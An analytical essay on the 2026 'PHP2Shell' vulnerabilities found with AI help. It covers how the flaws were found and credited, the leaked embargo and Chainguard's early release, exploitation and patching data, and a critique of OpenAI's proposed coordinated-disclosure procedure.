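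Ranking the bug below others was reasonable given the evidence available in 2024. But no outsider had reported it, so there was no deadline for publishing it. Deadlines like Project Zero's put pressure on vendors only when outsiders find the flaw, so one that a project's own staff notice can wait indefinitely.

### Ten weeks of repair

In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team for the wider PHP ecosystem, with a grant from Alpha-Omega, the project that also helps maintainers sort Anthropic's reports. On July 30 the security firm Calif began an audit at the Foundation's request, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. On August 11 Calif researcher Ryan Austin reported that the problem from 2024 could let an attacker run code remotely. OpenAI's researchers reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route of attack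 on August 24, and OpenAI reported one more on September 18.

Accounts differ on who found the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), which follows OpenAI's announcement, reports that Calif found the first flaw and Wiz independently found another. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) credits Calif with one flaw and Wiz with both. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, also listed Quarkslab among the discoverers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Some of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish PHP's contractor, who noticed a symptom, from Calif, which proved that an attacker could use it. It is still unclear who first reported the second flaw.

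How much credit the AI models deserve is also disputed. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial findings and an unreleased OpenAI model to build the attack, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts. A person had also noticed the weak spot two years earlier, so the model did not have to search all of PHP unaided.

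Calif and OpenAI worked in the same program on the same code, so their matching reports on August 11 are weak evidence of how easily independent researchers would rediscover the bug. Wiz's report 13 days later is better evidence, and suggests a rediscovery rate far above the 2017 estimates.

The Foundation made the repair its top priority from August 11. Its funding let several people work on the problem full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock. They also had other reports to handle. Between July and the release in October, PHP published 15 CVE identifiers and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

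The fix required major changes to PHP's engine and was released 71 days after Calif's report. That met a 90-day deadline, but a 30-day deadline like those Anthropic and Project Zero are adopting would have expired on September 10, eight days before OpenAI reported the last attack route. Publishing then would have exposed most of the web. A strict deadline in 2024 might have helped more, because it would have forced the team to choose among imperfect fixes.

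### Twenty-three hours in October

PHP planned to release the fix on October 22 at 14:00 UTC. Linux distributions and other suppliers had the patches in advance so that everyone could update at once. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's timeline of how that plan collapsed. The table adds observations from Amazon, Cloudflare and the security company ELLIO.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
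|---|---|
| October 17 | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it forward a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first exploit code |
| About 05:00 | Cloudflare switches on protective rules for its customers |
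| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired software |
| About 08:30 | ELLIO sees the first scanning for vulnerable servers |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who posted the numbers on Hacker News, a discussion site. The consultant, who later apologized, wanted to warn administrators who follow PHP's usual four-week release cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. A contact had told the consultant there was no embargo, and the contact's own source had said the same. The rumors contained no technical details and gave the wrong release time and a severity of 10.

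PHP responded by moving the release to October 21, which still gave suppliers some hours to prepare. Calif's mistake did more damage. The company deleted its video, but copies kept circulating and helped other people work out the attack.

Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, received the patches under embargo and released software containing them more than six hours early. The Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo on its own and disregarding weeks of shared work, because the early release let attackers compare the repaired programs with the old ones while other users still had no update.

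Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologized on LinkedIn but defended the decision to break the embargo. According to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, Lorenc told POLITICO that there was enough evidence to justify it and that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which others dispute. On LinkedIn, Lorenc described consulting several other researchers first, releasing the fix to everyone instead of only to customers, and notifying the group immediately afterward. Lorenc denied causing problems for other defenders but conceded that the evidence needed for such a decision is a gray area.

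The timings partly support Lorenc. Amazon saw exploit code almost six hours before Chainguard's release, so the code cannot have come from that release. The first scanning ELLIO saw, described in *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide from Pentest-Tools.com, came about 50 minutes after the release. The release might have prompted the scanning, or attackers might have finished tools they had begun after seeing Calif's video.

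The procedure is harder to defend. In an August guide for maintainers of PHP projects, the PHP Foundation advised that once details leak, the embargo is effectively over and they should publish as soon as possible. The guide also leaves the timeline to the maintainer. Chainguard could have shown the Foundation its evidence and asked for an immediate release. The Foundation could also have moved faster after the video. It waited another 18 hours, during which suppliers finished preparing and attackers wrote code.

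Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticizes an unnamed vendor for switching on protective rules across its whole network before disclosure. Fastly, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, objected because attackers can send requests to such a network, see which ones it blocks, and work out what the rules detect. Cloudflare's early rules fit that description. But they also protected customers on its free plan who had no patch to install, and according to Amazon, exploit code already existed when the rules went live, so they probably gave attackers little help. Fastly's argument would be stronger for a flaw that was still secret.

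Akamai, which also sells protection to websites, objected to insiders racing to confirm the leak, reproduce the attack or publish first. It approved of a vendor that had confirmed the leak but withheld technical details, and criticized a researcher who published an exploit before the release. It did not name Chainguard. Both companies compete with others in this market, so their complaints deserve some caution, though Akamai's point about early access becoming a marketing asset seems fair.

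Nobody has explained the attempt on October 17. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's finding that it came from an anonymized address, which suggests an attacker. Amazon did not know how the sender had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Someone may have leaked the details, or a stranger may have found the bug independently. Barron later noted that no exploitation had been reported before the fix, which is consistent with a failed or untested attempt against a decoy.

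### Millions of attempts, few known break-ins

Security agencies treated the flaws as an emergency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, advised organizations that could not patch to consider disconnecting their systems, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. The FBI gave similar advice, according to Business Today's *FBI urges businesses to patch or pull offline vulnerable PHP systems immediately*. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, posted an "urgent request for everyone to take action tonight".

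Many organizations followed the advice. Britain took 32 government services offline, and Dutch government services, the Metropolitan Police in London and parts of Wikipedia also went offline. In the United States, the St. Louis Federal Reserve took FRED, its public database of economic statistics, offline. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its guidance.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. These figures measure attackers' interest, because sending the same request to a million servers takes almost no effort. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives more detailed figures from Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which by October 26 had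 recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code to run.

Reports of actual break-ins were rarer and less reliable. Palo Alto Networks' research group withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Sophos, another security company, also withdrew its initial report of a successful attack on a customer, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

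The first well-documented successful attacks came on October 24, three days after the fix, against decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Attackers gained control 35 times, but Karimi had deliberately made the servers easy to attack. Two days later the security company Dream reported that attackers had broken into 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to gain full control, then stole passwords and private keys. According to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), the targets were Palo Alto Networks devices whose management pages were open to the internet, and three appeared to belong to US government environments.

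Experts disagree about how dangerous the flaws were. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz ranked them among the most severe in PHP and "arguably in software history". Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quoted specialists who thought the flaws had turned out less harmful than people first feared. A working attack depends on how memory is laid out in the target's build of PHP, and an attacker usually can't learn that remotely without crashing the process. Kaspersky, a security company, identified about 19,000 devices in its investigation, and attackers had selected only 240 of them as targets.

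In *PHP vulnerabilities*, a Bloomberg Opinion commentary, Lee interprets the same calm as the biggest victory for defenders so far, because researchers found the flaws before criminals did. Finding them first clearly mattered, since a criminal with ten weeks of secret access could have taken their time choosing targets. But the difficulty of the attack explains more of the calm after October 21 than patching does, because tens of millions of servers appeared to remain unpatched and attackers still broke into few of them.

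That protection may not last. Trail of Bits, the security firm that works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, has an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said works against ordinary production servers under load, in the two most common setups. If attackers build an equivalent, the number of unpatched servers will matter much more than it did in October. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed. Security executive Howard Hughes, quoted in ITPro, pointed out that attackers could read passwords and database credentials from a server's memory without taking it over.

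### Who installed the fix

Censys, which scans the internet, counted PHP services that report their version number. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that about 4.3 million services updated on each of October 22 and 23, but the daily figure soon fell to roughly 346,000. On October 26, Censys found 32.4 million services on a vulnerable version and 9.9 million that had moved to a safe one, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) put the number of vulnerable services at 29.6 million by October 30, and about 29 million remained in early November.

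No finished update existed for most of these servers. About 24 million of the 43 million services that reported a version, or 56 percent, ran PHP 8.1 or older, which the project no longer supports. Unusually, the PHP team published repairs for three of the old branches, but only as source code that an administrator has to build. Only 8.8 million vulnerable services could simply move to a finished release. Tom's Hardware puts the share of installations on unsupported versions higher, at nearly 73 percent.

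The true number of vulnerable servers could be higher or lower than the Censys count. Linux distributions often repair old versions without changing the version number, so Censys counts some safe servers as vulnerable. But 57 percent of the PHP services it found do not show their version, and the count leaves them out.

Patching speed depended heavily on who was responsible for updates. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that ran supported PHP versions but did not yet show a fixed version on October 22.

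| Who updates PHP | Fixed two days after release | Fixed two weeks after release |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of a rented cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

IPinfo chose five networks of hosting companies that are known to update PHP for their customers, so the first row shows what good hosting can do but is weak evidence about hosting in general. The second row leaves out owners who updated on the first day, which makes cloud customers look slower than they were. The gap is still too wide for those choices to explain. Two thirds of the cloud sites that stayed vulnerable had already been at least four releases behind, and their owners did not change their habits during a global emergency in which a prime minister issued a warning.

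People who did update had to do it again soon afterward, and each emergency makes administrators less willing to respond to the next. On October 26 PHP issued new versions because of a flaw in Brotli, an outside compression library it uses, and attacks on that flaw began the same day. In November, researchers disclosed phpAfterShell, which uses PHP's upload-tracking feature to get around the October fix. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* counts 17 flaws repaired in the November release, seven of them critical, while Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* counts 18 in the newest branch.

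### How fast a patch becomes an attack

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that example attack code used to appear a month or two after a flaw became public, and that criminals' ready-made tools took another month or two to include it. He said those steps now take hours or days. In the interview, published by Khaleej Times as *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he also said that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of flaws and that he saw no sign of that share rising.

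Himanshu Anand, the security analyst who was the eleventh person to report a flaw in an online store, compared the source code of the web framework React before and after several security patches. He used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, this used to take experienced specialists days.

The PHP flaws showed that a working exploit is not enough for a successful attack campaign. Exploit code was circulating before the patch existed, but the first confirmed successful attack took three more days and hit an unusually easy target. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 noted that many of the circulating exploits were clearly AI-generated, by people who lacked the knowledge to make them work. AI reduces the time it takes to understand a patch, but in October 2026 it still took skill to make an exploit work on thousands of differently built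 servers, and Anand's half hour did not include that work.

Some flaws, such as two disclosed in the Linux kernel in spring 2026, are easier to exploit across different systems. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script gave an attacker full control of nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week after Copy Fail was published, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw named Dirty Frag. Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with the distributions, but other people independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

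PHP's embargo lasted ten weeks and Dirty Frag's less than a day, so the planned length of an embargo is a poor guide to whether it will hold. Copy Fail had probably shown many people where to look for Dirty Frag, whereas the PHP attack needed a long chain of difficult steps. The kernel's rule that reporters should treat any bug found with AI help as public would have done little harm for Dirty Frag, since secrecy failed almost immediately. For PHP, the same rule would have given attackers a ten-week head start, unless public disclosure had brought in enough help to finish the repair sooner. Maintainers would do better to decide whether to keep each flaw secret based on how hard it is to find and exploit, though they have to guess at both.

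### OpenAI's five stages

On October 21 OpenAI proposed a procedure for the next flaw of this size, based on what it had learned from PHP. Zorz summarizes *Coordinated disclosure of critical vulnerabilities*, which is meant for flaws that affect many products at once:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around it.
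2. Organizations that need time to prepare get a head start. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix for an old release, and a security company might write filtering rules.
3. Governments join. For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, its national cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies abroad.
4. Once the plan is settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, service providers and operators.
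5. After the release, the participants publish guidance and help people install the fix.

Whether an organization hears early would depend on how many people it protects or what part it plays in protecting them, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Some participants would receive only signs of attack to look for in their logs, while others would receive a working exploit. Maintainers would make the final decision about access. The group would reconsider the date if attackers began using the flaw, details leaked, a public code change revealed the flaw, or the repair stalled.

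The first stage would help if the search for ways around a fix were good enough. If PHP's partners ran such a search in September, they missed phpAfterShell.

The trustworthiness criterion covers only the first recipient. The Hacker News leak came from a consultant at the end of a chain of people, at least two of whom believed there was no embargo. A better safeguard would be to label the information itself with the conditions for sharing it, as in the Traffic Light Protocol, which Akamai recommends for marking who may know what and when. The labels would have stopped the consultant's well-meant post, but following them is voluntary, so they would not have stopped a deliberate leak.

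Early notice also favors large companies. Cloudflare and Amazon had time to prepare protections for their customers, but a volunteer-run repository that many administrators use to install PHP had no update on release day, and PHP advised users to get the software elsewhere. OpenAI's promise to treat comparable organizations alike would not help a volunteer if no organization on the list is comparable. Small suppliers may need earlier notice than large ones because they take longer to prepare.

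OpenAI's third stage would give some governments access before most of the operators who need to install the fix, which raises the same worries about leaks and spying as Europe's reporting law. Agencies do need some notice, since a national warning takes time to write and Takaichi's post probably got more Japanese companies to patch that night than any security advisory could have. But they could write one from the release date, the affected versions and the advice to users, and a working exploit would add little.

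The maintainers' final say also gives them less control than it seems to. In October, the people who set PHP's release date relied on Calif not to publish a video, on Chainguard to wait, and on three teams of researchers to keep their working attacks secret. Maintainers can exclude a company from the next embargo, as the Foundation might now do with Chainguard, but Barron told POLITICO that she hoped the two could rebuild trust. The procedure also doesn't settle the gray area that Lorenc described. A rule agreed in advance, which would have been useful to PHP at 02:00 on October 21, could let any participant call for an immediate release by showing evidence of attacks and require a named person to answer within an hour.

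OpenAI asked for comments on how long embargoes should last and how to repair unsupported versions. The second question is the most pressing because PHP has 24 million old installations. OpenAI also asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to. Its long-term idea is constant scanning of the whole internet that would either alert a site's owner or install the fix automatically.

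This could reach servers that ordinary patching misses, but it would need permission, because otherwise the scanner would be breaking into computers. Failed PHP attacks crash the process they target, so even a well-meant repair could take a site down. If an unauthorized repair crashed a hospital's website, it would be hard to distinguish from an attack. The hosting companies in IPinfo's study reached nearly every customer within two days by installing updates, because their customers had already agreed to let someone else do it.
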